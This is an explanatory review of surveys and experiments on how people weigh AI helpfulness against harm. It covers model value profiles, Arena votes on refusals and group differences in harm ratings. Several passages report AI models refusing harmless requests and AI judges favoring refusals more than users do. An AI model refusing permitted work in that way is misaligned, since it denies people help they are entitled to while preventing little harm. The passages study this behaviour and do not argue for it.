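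Nine of the 23 models put safety first, seven put honesty first and seven put equity first. None put helpfulness or autonomy first, although about 37% of participants did. Mitic and colleagues call these participants "constitutionally homeless." That percentage depends on how ties are treated, and the gap between models and participants on helpfulness depends partly on the labels. The gap on autonomy is better established, since 60% of participants gave autonomy more weight than any model did.

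No model gave more than half of its weight to any one value, but this result is much less informative than it sounds. Each value appears in only four of the ten scenarios, so a model that always answers consistently can't give any value a weight above 0.4.

The models' profiles also differ less from one another than people's do. They fill about 2% of the space that the participants' profiles span. The figure is that low partly because it compares 23 models with 1,649 people. When the researchers compared the models with 23 random participants, measured with the same precision, the figure was 23% (range 8% to 62%).

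Newer models gave autonomy less weight than older ones in every family except Grok. Nearly all of the decline was in the resignation and satire scenarios, where the average share of choices for autonomy fell by 22 percentage points. In the drone and cancer scenarios, that share was already mostly low in older models. Safety training might explain low autonomy in dangerous situations, but it less obviously explains why models would stop writing resignation letters on request. The evidence for an industry-wide trend is fairly thin. It comes from a few scenarios, and the main test gives a p-value of 0.013, but a version that counts all six families equally gives 0.18. The newest models in the audit, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, are also no longer current.

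### How much do people lose from the available models?

To measure how well a model suits a person, Mitic and colleagues multiply the person's weight on each value by the model's weight on it and add the results:

fit = (person's safety weight × model's safety weight) + … + (person's equity weight × model's equity weight)

A model would fit a person best if it put all of its weight on the value that person weights most. Its fit would then equal the person's weight on that value. The person's regret is the difference between this maximum fit and the fit of the best available model.

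For the person described earlier, with weights of 0.4 on safety, 0.3 on honesty, 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.1 on autonomy, the maximum fit is 0.4. Among the 23 models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 fit best, at about 0.256, so the regret is 0.144. The average regret for all participants is 0.140. People who put safety first have the lowest average regret, 0.106, and those who put autonomy first have the highest, 0.201.

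The researchers then looked for small menus of models that would serve people better. Two imaginary models, one devoted entirely to honesty and the other entirely to autonomy, would cut average regret to 0.074, 47% below the figure for all 23 real models. Adding a third, devoted to safety, would cut it to 0.032. But people who put equity first would then have a regret of 0.215, compared with 0.175 under the real models. This is an instance of the trilemma in the paper's title, in which a developer who has to keep the menu small may be unable to give everyone their best match and also keep regret similar across groups.

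A developer could also add to the existing models instead of replacing them. A model devoted to autonomy would be the best first addition, whether the goal was to reduce average regret or the regret of the worst-served group. The best additions after that depend on the goal. Adding honesty and safety would bring the total reduction to 81% for average regret but only 17% for the worst-served group. Adding equity and honesty instead would bring it to 74% for average regret and 64% for the worst-served group.

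These numbers depend heavily on the definition of fit. A model that answered all ten scenarios exactly as the person in the example did would have a fit of 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30, and a regret of 0.10. The formula counts even this perfect match as a substantial loss because it compares the match with a model that cares only about safety. Few people would want such an assistant, and no model that answered every scenario consistently could get that profile.

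Mitic and colleagues therefore tried a second measure, the distance between a person's profile and the nearest model's. By this measure, the two single-minded models do 3.6 times worse than the 23 real ones. Three carefully chosen moderate profiles would do slightly better than all 23 real models, and two would do almost as well. The best pair includes a profile with a weight of 0.31 on autonomy, about twice the highest weight in any real model. Both measures support offering a model that defers more to users, but only the first supports single-minded models.

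### Political and demographic differences

The researchers recruited at least 100 people at each of five points from very progressive to very conservative. Political identity had almost no relationship with which value people put first. Cramér's V was 0.05, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one, and an association that small could easily be due to chance. The clearest political difference was that progressives gave equity about 21% more weight than very conservative people did.

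Other differences were also small. People who rated themselves as better with technology gave safety slightly more weight and autonomy slightly less. Older people gave autonomy more weight and equity less. Women gave equity about 3 percentage points more weight than men, and no other gender difference exceeded 1.4 points. The strongest correlation with age or technical skill was −0.11, between technical skill and autonomy, which explains about 1% of the variation in autonomy weights. Ten choices measure a person's weights imprecisely, which makes correlations look weaker than they are, but this imprecision is unlikely to hide a large divide.

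These comparisons use whole profiles, which average over medicine, drones, loans and satire, so groups could still disagree sharply about a particular subject. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) found much larger political differences on social media posts. In late 2021, the researchers showed each of 2,564 US adults 16 cases in which someone had posted misinformation. The posts denied the 2020 election result, the Holocaust or climate change, or opposed vaccination. Cases also varied in who posted, how many followers they had, whether it was a repeat offense and what happened as a result. For each case, respondents decided whether to remove the posts and whether to penalize the account.

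Respondents chose to remove posts in 58% of climate cases, 66% of vaccine cases, 69% of election cases and 71% of Holocaust cases. Democrats left posts up in only a small minority of cases. Republicans split almost evenly on three of the subjects and mostly left climate denial up, while independents fell between the two parties. The poster's politics made little difference, so respondents were not simply punishing the other side.

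Compared with no consequences, severe consequences made respondents 9 percentage points more likely to choose removal and 19 points more likely to choose suspending the account. In the election cases, the severe consequence was a violent demonstration with five deaths. The middle level, a peaceful demonstration, did not significantly change decisions compared with no consequences.

Kozyreva and colleagues asked people whether to remove posts. They varied the harm but not the amount of speech that would be lost, so their results don't show how much speech people would give up to prevent a given amount of harm. Republicans were more reluctant to remove posts, which could mean that they care less about the harm, care more about free speech, or doubt that the posts caused the harm. Removing posts also limits the freedom of the people who wrote them, and people may not think about an AI system's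 output that way.

### Differences between countries

A survey by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, suggests that people treat AI output differently from speech. In March 2024, they asked 1,756 people in the United States and 1,800 in Germany to rate how important four criteria were when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). People who supported free speech more strongly gave slightly higher ratings to preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful output, whereas in research on social media, support for free speech often goes with opposition to moderation.

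| Criterion | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Safety | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reducing bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promoting positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Women rated safety about half a point higher than men after adjustment for other characteristics, and the gender gap was larger in the United States. Supporters of the Democrats and of the German Greens rated all four criteria higher than other people did.

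Americans rated all four criteria, including safety, higher than Germans did. They may care more about all four, or they may just use the top of the scale more readily. Comparing criteria within each country largely cancels out a general tendency to give high ratings. Americans rated accuracy 0.37 points above safety, while Germans rated it 0.15 points below, so safety mattered more to Germans, relative to accuracy, than to Americans. But importance ratings can't show how much accuracy either group would give up for more safety.

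In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI and had them choose one from each pair (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI," and put either governments or technology firms in charge, at either the national or the international level. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed for safety instead of innovation. That was about four times the effect of who was in charge, or of whether they acted nationally or internationally.

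The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weaker still in India. Respondents in China also leaned toward safety, but not by a statistically significant margin. Germans favored safety more strongly than Americans did, which is consistent with the comparison of ratings within countries but not with the raw safety ratings.

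Weaker effects can also result from respondents choosing more randomly. In India, 53% of respondents failed an attention check, compared with 40% in Germany. But the check was demanding, and the results changed little when Lundgren and Tallberg excluded everyone who failed it. Inattention is an even less likely explanation for China, where only 31% failed.

Within countries, left-right ideology made no difference to the preference for safety. People who saw AI as risky favored safety more strongly, though it isn't clear whether they cared more about a given harm or expected more harm. In an exploratory comparison, the effect of safety was 8.5 percentage points smaller among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. If the people who write AI policies resemble the first group, their preferences might not reflect everyone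 else's.

These choices don't show how much innovation people would give up for a given amount of safety, because the proposals don't specify how much of either they would deliver. One respondent might imagine preventing a catastrophe by slowing innovation slightly, while another might imagine slowing it greatly for a small gain in safety.

### Faster decisions or fewer wrongful rejections

Only one of these surveys measured how much harm different groups would accept for a given gain, and it concerned government benefits rather than AI assistants. AI can process benefit claims faster than officials can, but it may wrongly reject more people. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) measured how much accuracy claimants and non-claimants would give up for speed.

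Their first two studies asked people to choose between an official and an AI program on a scale from 0, definitely the official, to 100, definitely the program. In the United States, 987 people considered programs that saved one to six weeks of an eight-week wait but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more claims. On average, people would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections to save a week. In the United Kingdom, 1,462 people considered a four-week wait for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people with low incomes, and would accept 5 points more per week saved. The two results are similar when the time saved is measured as a share of the wait, at about 0.2 points for each 1% saved.

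Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the program decide, by 5.9 points on the 100-point scale in the United States and 5.7 in the United Kingdom. This gap could reflect a general distrust of AI rather than a different weighting of speed against accuracy. People in the British study slightly preferred an official even when the program was exactly as fast and accurate.

The third study avoided this problem by having 800 Americans, half of them claimants, choose between two AI programs. Each person saw 30 pairs. The programs shortened a 40-day wait by 0 to 50% and raised the chance of a wrongful rejection by 0 to 50%. Half of the participants answered for themselves, and the largest changes affected their choices as follows:

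| | Claimants | Non-claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a 50% shorter wait on the chance of choosing a program | +11 points | +19 points |
| Effect of 50% more wrongful rejections | −58 points | −64 points |
| Speed given up to avoid 1% more wrongful rejections | 5.3% | 3.4% |

The last row divides the second by the first. It is approximate because it uses effects on the chance of choosing a program instead of utilities. Judging from the confidence intervals, the standard errors are about 0.7 for claimants and 0.3 for non-claimants, so the difference of 1.9 is probably real. Dong and colleagues report the inverse ratio. For each 1% gain in speed, claimants would accept 0.2 points more wrongful rejections and non-claimants would accept 0.3 points more.

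Claimants had a higher exchange rate because they cared less about speed, not because they worried more about wrongful rejections. Across all the levels, their weight on accuracy was 9% smaller than that of non-claimants, while their weight on speed was 51% smaller. Noisier choices would have reduced both weights by the same proportion, so noise can't explain the higher exchange rate. Similarly, in a study of AI assistants, a group that seems especially cautious might just have less use for full answers.

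Dong and colleagues also asked the other half of the participants to answer as a member of the other group would. Claimants correctly predicted that non-claimants would accept 0.3 points of wrongful rejections per 1% gain in speed. Non-claimants predicted 0.4 for claimants, twice the true figure. Claimants got the ratio right partly by luck, because they underestimated how much non-claimants cared about accuracy.

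The British study gives clearer evidence that non-claimants were worse at predicting. Participants earned a small bonus for each prediction within 5 points of the other group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness to let the program decide by 4.2 points, while claimants' average error was 0.9 points and not statistically significant. Knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits did not noticeably improve non-claimants' predictions. Because even well-meaning outsiders may guess wrong, a developer who wants to know how people at particular risk weigh harm should ask them directly.

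### Guardrails that some people reject

People who can write their own answers sometimes raise concerns that a list of options would leave out. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed a few sentences from each of 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries on how an AI system should behave. The answers come from PRISM, a public data set of people's views on AI and their conversations with it.

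About 11% of respondents mentioned guardrails, the restrictions on what an AI system may say. Of these 162 people, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them and 11% had mixed feelings. In a separate category, 21% of all respondents asked for people to be kept free from danger, and nobody opposed this. So people who reject guardrails don't necessarily want more harm. Some of them called guardrails censorship. One person said that a book with detailed information about suicide methods had reduced their suicidal thoughts. The same person complained that an AI system had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

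Several people with mixed feelings wanted the assistant to recognize a user's real intentions, or to give a warning that the user could override. These options could be useful levels in a choice experiment, because they might satisfy people on both sides better than a uniformly stricter or looser policy.

Among the 11% of respondents who mentioned guardrails without being prompted, men were about 26 percentage points less likely than women to be clearly in favor. The difference was statistically significant only when Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale grouped mixed answers with negative ones. It was also one of many exploratory comparisons, and two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately. The other 89% of respondents may have no strong opinion about guardrails, or may take some restrictions for granted.

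### What each survey traded

| Study | Respondents | What they chose or rated | Can an exchange rate be recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitic and colleagues | 1,649 US adults | Responses that favor one of two values, with one scenario per pair | No. The amounts of help and harm don't vary. |
| Kozyreva and colleagues | 2,564 US adults | Removing harmful posts or leaving them up | No. The harm varies, but the amount of speech lost doesn't. |
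| Jungherr and Rauchfleisch | 1,756 people in the US and 1,800 in Germany | Importance of four criteria, rated separately | No. Nobody had to give anything up. |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | 14,239 people in seven countries | Regulation for safety or for innovation | No. The proposals give no amounts. |
| Dong and colleagues | 3,249 benefit claimants and non-claimants in the US and UK | Faster decisions or fewer wrongful rejections | Yes, for each group, but only for decisions about benefits. |
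| Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale | 1,500 people in 75 countries | Descriptions of good AI behavior in their own words | No. The answers show what people mentioned, not what they would trade. |

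## Do survey choices match choices between real AI responses?

People who compare actual AI responses rarely vote for a refusal. Most of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a public website where visitors type a request, see responses from two anonymous AI models, and vote for one of them or for a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch labeled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, about 88% accurate, to label the rest. The labels distinguish "ethical" refusals, which cite safety, law or morality, from "technical" refusals, which cite something the model can't do, such as looking up today's gold price. A response with a disclaimer mentions such a concern but still attempts the task.

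| Response | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Answer with technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

In the survey by Mitic and colleagues, by contrast, 57% of consistent choices were for the response that withheld a schedule for stopping an antidepressant. The two results are compatible. The survey request was risky, and the response that withheld the schedule offered help with finding care. On Chatbot Arena, 70% of the ethical refusals were replies to requests that OpenAI's moderation software did not flag, such as jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusing those requests deprives the user of help and prevents little or no harm.

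Votes on harmless requests therefore contain almost no information about how people weigh harm. In the fireworks example, the full answer had a helpfulness of 4 and an expected harm of 2, and the refusal had a helpfulness of 1. Someone would prefer the refusal at any exchange rate above 1.5. If the full answer's expected harm were 0.05, the exchange rate would have to be above 60, so nearly everyone would vote for the full answer, including people who weigh harm heavily.

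### Dangerous requests and AI judges

Ethical refusals did somewhat better when the software had flagged the request. They won 11% of those comparisons and lost 43%, compared with 7% and 55% for other requests. Even for requests about illegal activity, they lost more often (34%) than they won (15%).

Some of this improvement may occur because the other model is also more likely to refuse dangerous requests, not because people accept refusals more readily. When both models refuse, each refusal has a weaker alternative to beat, and ties are more common. The published rates for flagged and unflagged requests don't adjust for this. The paper also gives identical rates for sexual and violent requests, and for two categories of illegal requests, which could be a copying error.

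Ethical refusals won about 9 percentage points more often for each additional standard deviation of length. Pasch suggests that people appreciate reasons and alternatives, but measured only the refusals' length and similarity to the request, so the results can't show which part of a longer refusal people liked.

AI models judge ethical refusals much more leniently than users do. In the same comparisons, leaving out ties, users chose the ethical refusal 14% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o 38% and Meta's Llama 3 70B 32%. For technical refusals, the figures were much closer, at 26% for users, 31% for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama 3. The AI judges may consider harm to other people that the user ignores, or their safety training may have taught them to favor the wording of refusals. Both models are now old, but a developer who trains a system on judgments like these instead of users' votes will probably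 get a system that refuses more.

### Refusal style and the user's motive

Arena visitors write their own requests, so researchers can't separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of what people asked. The experiment in *Let Them Down Easy!* controlled both. Each participant made four requests with a harmless motive and four with a malicious one. Someone asking how vaccines work, for example, played either a medical student or the author of a speech against vaccines. Some participants saw full answers to the harmless requests and various kinds of refusal to the malicious ones, while the others saw the reverse. They rated each response from 1 to 7. The paper's regression coefficients imply these averages:

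| Response | Satisfaction, harmless motive | Satisfaction, malicious motive | Ethical appropriateness, harmless motive | Ethical appropriateness, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| General information without specifics | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
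| Flat refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

A flat refusal lowered satisfaction by about 3.5 points compared with a full answer, while giving only general information lowered it by 1.4 points.

A malicious motive lowered the ethical rating of full answers by 0.3 points and raised the rating of refusals by about 0.45, counting general information as a refusal. These effects nearly cancel out, leaving an overall difference of 0.07, so the paper's conclusion that motive barely matters is true only on average.

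The paper also reports that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals, but the averages mostly show the opposite. The discrepancy comes from a regression term that records whether the chatbot responded as it should have, answering harmless requests and refusing malicious ones. The term is redundant in this design because the motive and the response already determine it. The effects therefore can't be divided uniquely among the terms, but their totals, which give the averages in the table, are unaffected.

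Participants rated full answers to malicious requests as more ethically appropriate than any refusal. This doesn't show that they were indifferent to harm, because the researchers had checked that no response contained harmful content, and many of the requests, such as one about the benefits of a balanced diet, are hard to misuse. Participants were also playing a role when they answered. The experiment is good evidence of how much people dislike different ways of withholding help, but withholding help in these cases would have prevented almost no harm.

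The researchers also scored the same kinds of response with five reward models and GPT-4o. People preferred refusals that gave general information to every other kind of refusal, but the models often scored that kind lowest. Training a system on such scores would do little to encourage the partial answers that people like.

### Choice models fitted to Arena votes

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, fitted a mixed logit to LMArena votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025. In simplified form, the utility of a response is

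U = b × (features of the response) + c × (features of the model) + unmeasured model quality + noise

The response features include length, formatting, readability and tone, and the model features include scores on standard tests. The averages of the weights *b* and *c* depend on the request, so that requests with similar meanings have similar weights. By then, visitors could also vote that both responses were bad, which Caoui treats as choosing neither.

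People generally liked a positive tone and strongly disliked negative or tentative responses. Complex language made responses to math and coding requests more attractive but usually made practical advice less attractive. People differed mainly in which style they preferred.

Caoui's model has no term for refusals or harm, so any dislike of refusals ends up in other terms, such as the weight on tone or the average quality of models that refuse often. Researchers could add a term for refusals and let its weight vary by person and by how dangerous the request is. But the 2025 data identify people only within a session, and sessions average 1.2 votes. With so few votes per person, researchers would struggle to distinguish cautious people from people who happened to prefer one refusal.

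*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses a discrete choice model that covers people's preferences for sending risky requests and their choice of the AI model that responds best, given that it might refuse. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an answer is worth 3 to the user from a proprietary model and 2 from an open-source model, and a refusal is worth 0. Neither model refuses safe requests, so the user prefers the proprietary model for those. If the proprietary model refuses 60% of risky requests and the open-source model refuses 10%, the expected value of sending a risky request is 1.2 for the proprietary model and 1.8 for the open-source one, so the user chooses the latter.

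Similarly, Kireyev and Vitorino find that proprietary models give better responses and have larger market shares but refuse more, which allows weaker open-source models to compete for risky requests. Requiring all models to follow the same moderation policy could therefore increase the market share of proprietary models. In the example, if the open-source model also had to refuse 60% of risky requests, it would be worth only 0.8 for those requests, and the user would choose the proprietary model for everything.

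The market shares in such an analysis are predictions, because Arena visitors don't choose which models they see. If the predictions are right, a developer can't count every refusal as harm prevented, since some users will get the answer elsewhere.

### What a vote leaves out

LMArena votes can't show how a whole population weighs harm. Visitors select themselves, and according to Caoui they include many researchers, engineers and early adopters. Math and coding make up 21% of their English-language requests, compared with 5% to 12% of ChatGPT conversations. Caoui corrects for the mix of requests when estimating the benefits to typical users, but nobody can correct for the mix of people, because the public records don't include age, sex, politics or country. The language of the request and the content of the conversation are almost the only clues to who is voting.

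The person who votes on a response is also the person who asked for it. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask about household chemicals would use a full answer to poison somebody. The voter would see a clear and complete response but not the harm to the victim, who doesn't vote.

Voting also has no practical consequences, since visitors don't have to keep using the model they choose and nobody changes an assistant's policy because of one vote. Some visitors probably ask for dangerous instructions just to see which model will comply, then vote for that model even though they wouldn't want it to be widely available. Most of these problems make people look more permissive than they would be if they were choosing a policy whose effects they knew.

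### Hypothetical bias

A survey can describe the victims to people, but its choices are hypothetical. Economists call the gap between what people say they would choose and what they actually choose hypothetical bias. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, 2021) reviews the evidence from several fields. Choice experiments about health often show negligible bias, while those about consumer products and transport commonly show significant bias. Results on environmental questions are mixed. Studies define the bias too differently for their estimates to be put on one scale.

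Many studies in the review find bias in the total amount people say they would pay and in how many say they would buy anything at all, but not in the exchange rates between attributes after a correction for scale. This would happen if the only difference were that people chose more consistently in surveys than in real life, because consistency affects scale, which cancels out of an exchange rate. In the survey about medicines and household chemicals, people's choices between two assistants are therefore probably more reliable than their answers about whether they would use either one.

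Health experiments have a good record of matching real choices, but that record may not carry over to AI, where much of the harm may fall on strangers. In that respect, choosing an assistant is more like paying to protect a river than choosing a drug, and the evidence that survey choices match real ones is less reassuring for environmental choices.

### Consistent answers can still be misleading

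Some respondents may pick the less harmful assistant to look considerate, which is called social desirability bias. This is a bigger problem for exchange rates than general inconsistency because it could inflate the harm weight without changing the helpfulness weight. Suppose group A's real harm weight is −0.20, but its members answer as if it were −0.40. With a helpfulness weight of 0.04, researchers would report an exchange rate of 10 when the real one is 5. If group B felt less pressure to look considerate, part of the measured difference between the groups would come from that pressure and not from how they weigh harm.

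Such pressure might help explain why people's stated concern for safety barely predicted which responses they rewarded in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. However, that comparison used people's general priorities, not choices that specified the amount of harm.

Repeating a card doesn't detect social desirability bias. Someone who always chooses the less harmful assistant to make a good impression will choose the same way both times, and will also pass a check in which one assistant is better in every respect.

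Researchers could instead vary the social pressure by randomly assigning some people to answer an interviewer and others to answer anonymously online, then comparing the harm weights. A higher weight among the interviewed people would suggest that some of them were trying to look good. Researchers could also ask respondents what most people in their group would choose, since predicting a permissive choice reflects less badly on someone than making one. But people may predict badly, as the non-claimants did when Dong and colleagues asked them about benefit claimants.

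### Combining stated and actual choices

A common approach is to fit one model to both kinds of data and restrict how much the weights can differ, for example by allowing only their overall scale to change. The survey data add variation in harm that actual choices lack, and the actual choices show how consistently people behave. The approach works badly if the survey inflates only the harm weight.

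Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, make the weaker assumption that the same underlying traits affect both what people say and what they do, and that survey answers reveal those traits. What people say can then differ from what they do. For example, a person who reports a 90% chance of taking a job at any wage is clearly different from one who reports 90% at a high wage and 10% at a low one, even if both exaggerate. Researchers can therefore use the survey answers to compare people with similar traits.

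Suppose researchers want to know whether strict assistants drive people away. They can't just compare the users of strict and permissive assistants, because people who mind refusals less are more likely to have chosen a strict one. Let D be 1 if a person stops asking AI about medicines and 0 otherwise, X the assistant the person uses, and P the person's survey answers. The share of people who would stop if everyone used assistant *x* is

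μ(x) = ∫ E[D | X = x, P = p] dF(p)

Researchers group people by their survey answers, find the share of assistant *x*'s users in each group who stopped using it, and average these shares over the whole population. Each group must include some people who use that assistant.

In this invented example, the survey sorts half of all users as cautious and half as relaxed:

| | Cautious people | Relaxed people |
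|---|---|---|
| Use the strict assistant | 80% | 20% |
| Stop, if they use the strict assistant | 20% | 60% |
| Stop, if they use the permissive assistant | 10% | 20% |

Overall, 28% of the strict assistant's users stop, compared with 18% of the permissive assistant's users, a gap of 10 percentage points. But 40% would stop if everybody used the strict assistant, and 15% would if everybody used the permissive one, so the true effect of strictness is 25 points. The simple comparison understates this effect because most of the strict assistant's users are cautious people, who are less bothered by refusals.

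This calculation requires matched data, meaning survey answers and behavior from the same people. Researchers often have a survey of one sample and usage records from another. They would then know that 28% of the strict assistant's users stopped using it and, if the survey asked which assistant people use, that 80% of its users are cautious, but not which users stopped. If everyone who stopped was cautious, 17.5% of the whole population would stop if everyone used the strict assistant. If every relaxed user stopped, the figure would be 55%. The range for the permissive assistant is 11% to 45%, so researchers couldn't even tell which assistant more people would stop using.

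These ranges narrow considerably if we assume that relaxed people are at least as likely as cautious people to stop using either assistant. They become 28% to 55% for the strict assistant and 11% to 18% for the permissive one, so strictness increases the share who stop by 10 to 44 percentage points. Méango and colleagues derive the tightest possible bounds for the general case, where survey answers can take many values, and show how to allow for sampling error.

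The paper applies the method to retirement. In 2016, a US survey asked people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years in different states of health, and in 2018 it recorded their actual health and work. The stated answers implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Actual choices showed a smaller effect, and using the survey answers to adjust for differences between people hardly changed it. Under the paper's assumptions, hypothetical bias therefore mattered more than the differences between people who did and didn't fall ill. People correctly expected poor health to make them less likely to work, but they overestimated the effect.

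### A combined study of AI refusals

A study of refusals could begin with the choice cards about medicines and household chemicals. Respondents would also report their age, politics and any experience of serious harm. They would then use two real assistants for a few weeks each, in random order. Both assistants would stay within the developer's safety policy, but one would give more full answers and the other more partial answers. Respondents would then see how often each assistant answered in full and how often expert reviewers judged its answers risky, and choose one to keep for the next six months.

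Keeping an assistant for six months is a real consequence, and the figures would show some of the risk that other people face. Random order would also prevent people's first choice of assistant from distorting the comparison. If the developer couldn't assign assistants at random, researchers could get people's permission to link their survey answers to usage records, then apply the method for matched data. Without that link, they could calculate only bounds.

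Suppose the survey weights predict that 40% of group A and 62% of group B will keep the more permissive assistant. If the actual shares are 45% and 56%, both groups lean in the predicted direction, but only about half as strongly in log odds, the scale used in the logit formula. Noisier real choices would explain this, and the estimated exchange rates could still be right. If the actual shares are 60% and 62%, group A is almost as permissive as group B, despite being more cautious in the survey. Its members may have overstated their concern about harm, or they may have paid less attention to the risk figures once they were using the assistants.

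Even if the predictions were exact, researchers would need about 760 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 45% from 40%. A sample like Zou's, with 1,999 US users weighted to match the population that uses AI assistants, would be large enough for two equal groups.

The study could test only small differences in harm, because researchers can't ethically expose bystanders to a much more dangerous assistant. For severe harms, they would still have to rely on the survey. They would also have no data on real choices by people who don't use AI, so they would have to assume that non-users' survey answers are about as accurate as users'.

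## Do groups disagree about what is harmful or about how much harm matters?

People who choose a cautious AI assistant may care a great deal about harm, or they may expect full answers to hurt more people than others expect. Both possibilities affect the same term in a person's utility:

loss from harm = harm weight × perceived harm

Perceived harm is a person's own estimate of how likely a response is to hurt somebody, and how badly. Suppose Ana has a harm weight of 0.4 and thinks a full answer about sleeping pills carries 3 units of harm, while Ben has a harm weight of 0.8 and thinks the same answer carries 1.5. Multiplying weight by perceived harm gives both a utility loss of 1.2. If Ben sees half as much harm as Ana in every response and they value help equally, they will choose each response with the same probability. Nobody could tell from their choices that Ben cares twice as much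 about a given amount of harm.

The difference matters when people learn more about the facts. If Ana and Ben both learned that the answer carries only 1 unit of harm, Ana's loss would fall to 0.4 and Ben's to 0.8, so Ben would become the more cautious one.

### How to separate perception from weight

Researchers can tell respondents how much harm each option causes, as the cards about medicines and household chemicals do. If respondents accept the figures, differences in perceived harm can't explain why their choices differ. But a respondent who distrusts AI companies might see "5 per 10,000" and assume the real figure is 10. Their harm weight would then appear to be twice what it is.

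Researchers can also measure perceptions and put them into the choice model. They might show people a real answer and ask how many of 10,000 people who received it would come to harm. Most studies ask for a rating instead, for example from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Ratings are easier to give, but people also differ in scale use, meaning how they turn a perception into a number. In the simplest case,

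rating = c × perceived harm

A choice model that uses ratings in place of perceived harm estimates the harm weight divided by *c*. Someone who perceives the same harm as other people but gives ratings half as high would appear to give harm twice as much weight. This error affects only the harm weight, so unlike scale in a choice model, it distorts the exchange rate. Researchers could estimate *c* by having everyone rate a few cases with stated harms.

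Most studies of group differences have collected ratings but no choices. They can reveal differences in perception or scale use, but not in weights.

### Who finds AI responses toxic?

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI responses for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The responses were all to requests about gender, some of which were insulting. They came from a model without safety restrictions, which was sometimes instructed to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

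The researchers merged the five-point ratings into three levels (disagree, neutral and agree) and fitted an ordinal regression, a logit model for answers that have an order. In simplified form,

P(rating above level k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b × trait + rater effect + context effect − τₖ))

Here τₖ is the threshold for exceeding level *k*, and the rater effect allows for people who tend to agree with everything. The odds ratio, e^b, is the factor by which a trait multiplies the odds of a higher rating. An asterisk marks the differences that were significant at the 5% level:

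| Comparison | Toxicity | Bias | Emotional awareness | Sensitivity | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men vs. women | 0.82* | 0.79* | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Conservatives vs. liberals | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.27* | 1.28* | 1.00 |
| Black vs. White people | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.44* | 1.58* | 1.11 |
| Aged 51–60 vs. 18–30 | 0.91 | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.59* |
| Germany vs. United States | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

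The paper says men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did, but the 18% is a difference in odds. If 30% of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 26% of men would.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. The full regressions contain 70 comparisons, and seven were significant at the 5% level, where three or four would be expected even if no real differences existed. Only three would remain significant if the threshold were divided by 70 to correct for the number of comparisons: men's lower ratings for bias, Black participants' higher ratings for sensitivity, and the low helpfulness ratings from people aged 51 to 60. People over 60 did not give similarly low ratings, so helpfulness ratings do not fall steadily with age. The gender difference in toxicity ratings would not remain significant after the correction, although two other studies also found that women gave higher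 harm ratings.

Differences in how men and women use the rating scale probably don't explain the gender gap. If men were just reluctant to agree with statements, they would have given lower ratings for all five qualities, but their ratings were lower only for toxicity and bias. Women may notice more of the hostility in responses about gender. If so, the gap might be smaller or absent for topics such as advice about medicines.

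### Training models on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven open models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better- and worse-rated responses without a separate preference model. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results.

Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's ratings. Emotional awareness rose by 0.049 when models were trained on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', and by 0.046 when they were trained on White people's ratings instead of Black people's. These effects are modest. Training on everybody's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between the models trained on women's and men's ratings.

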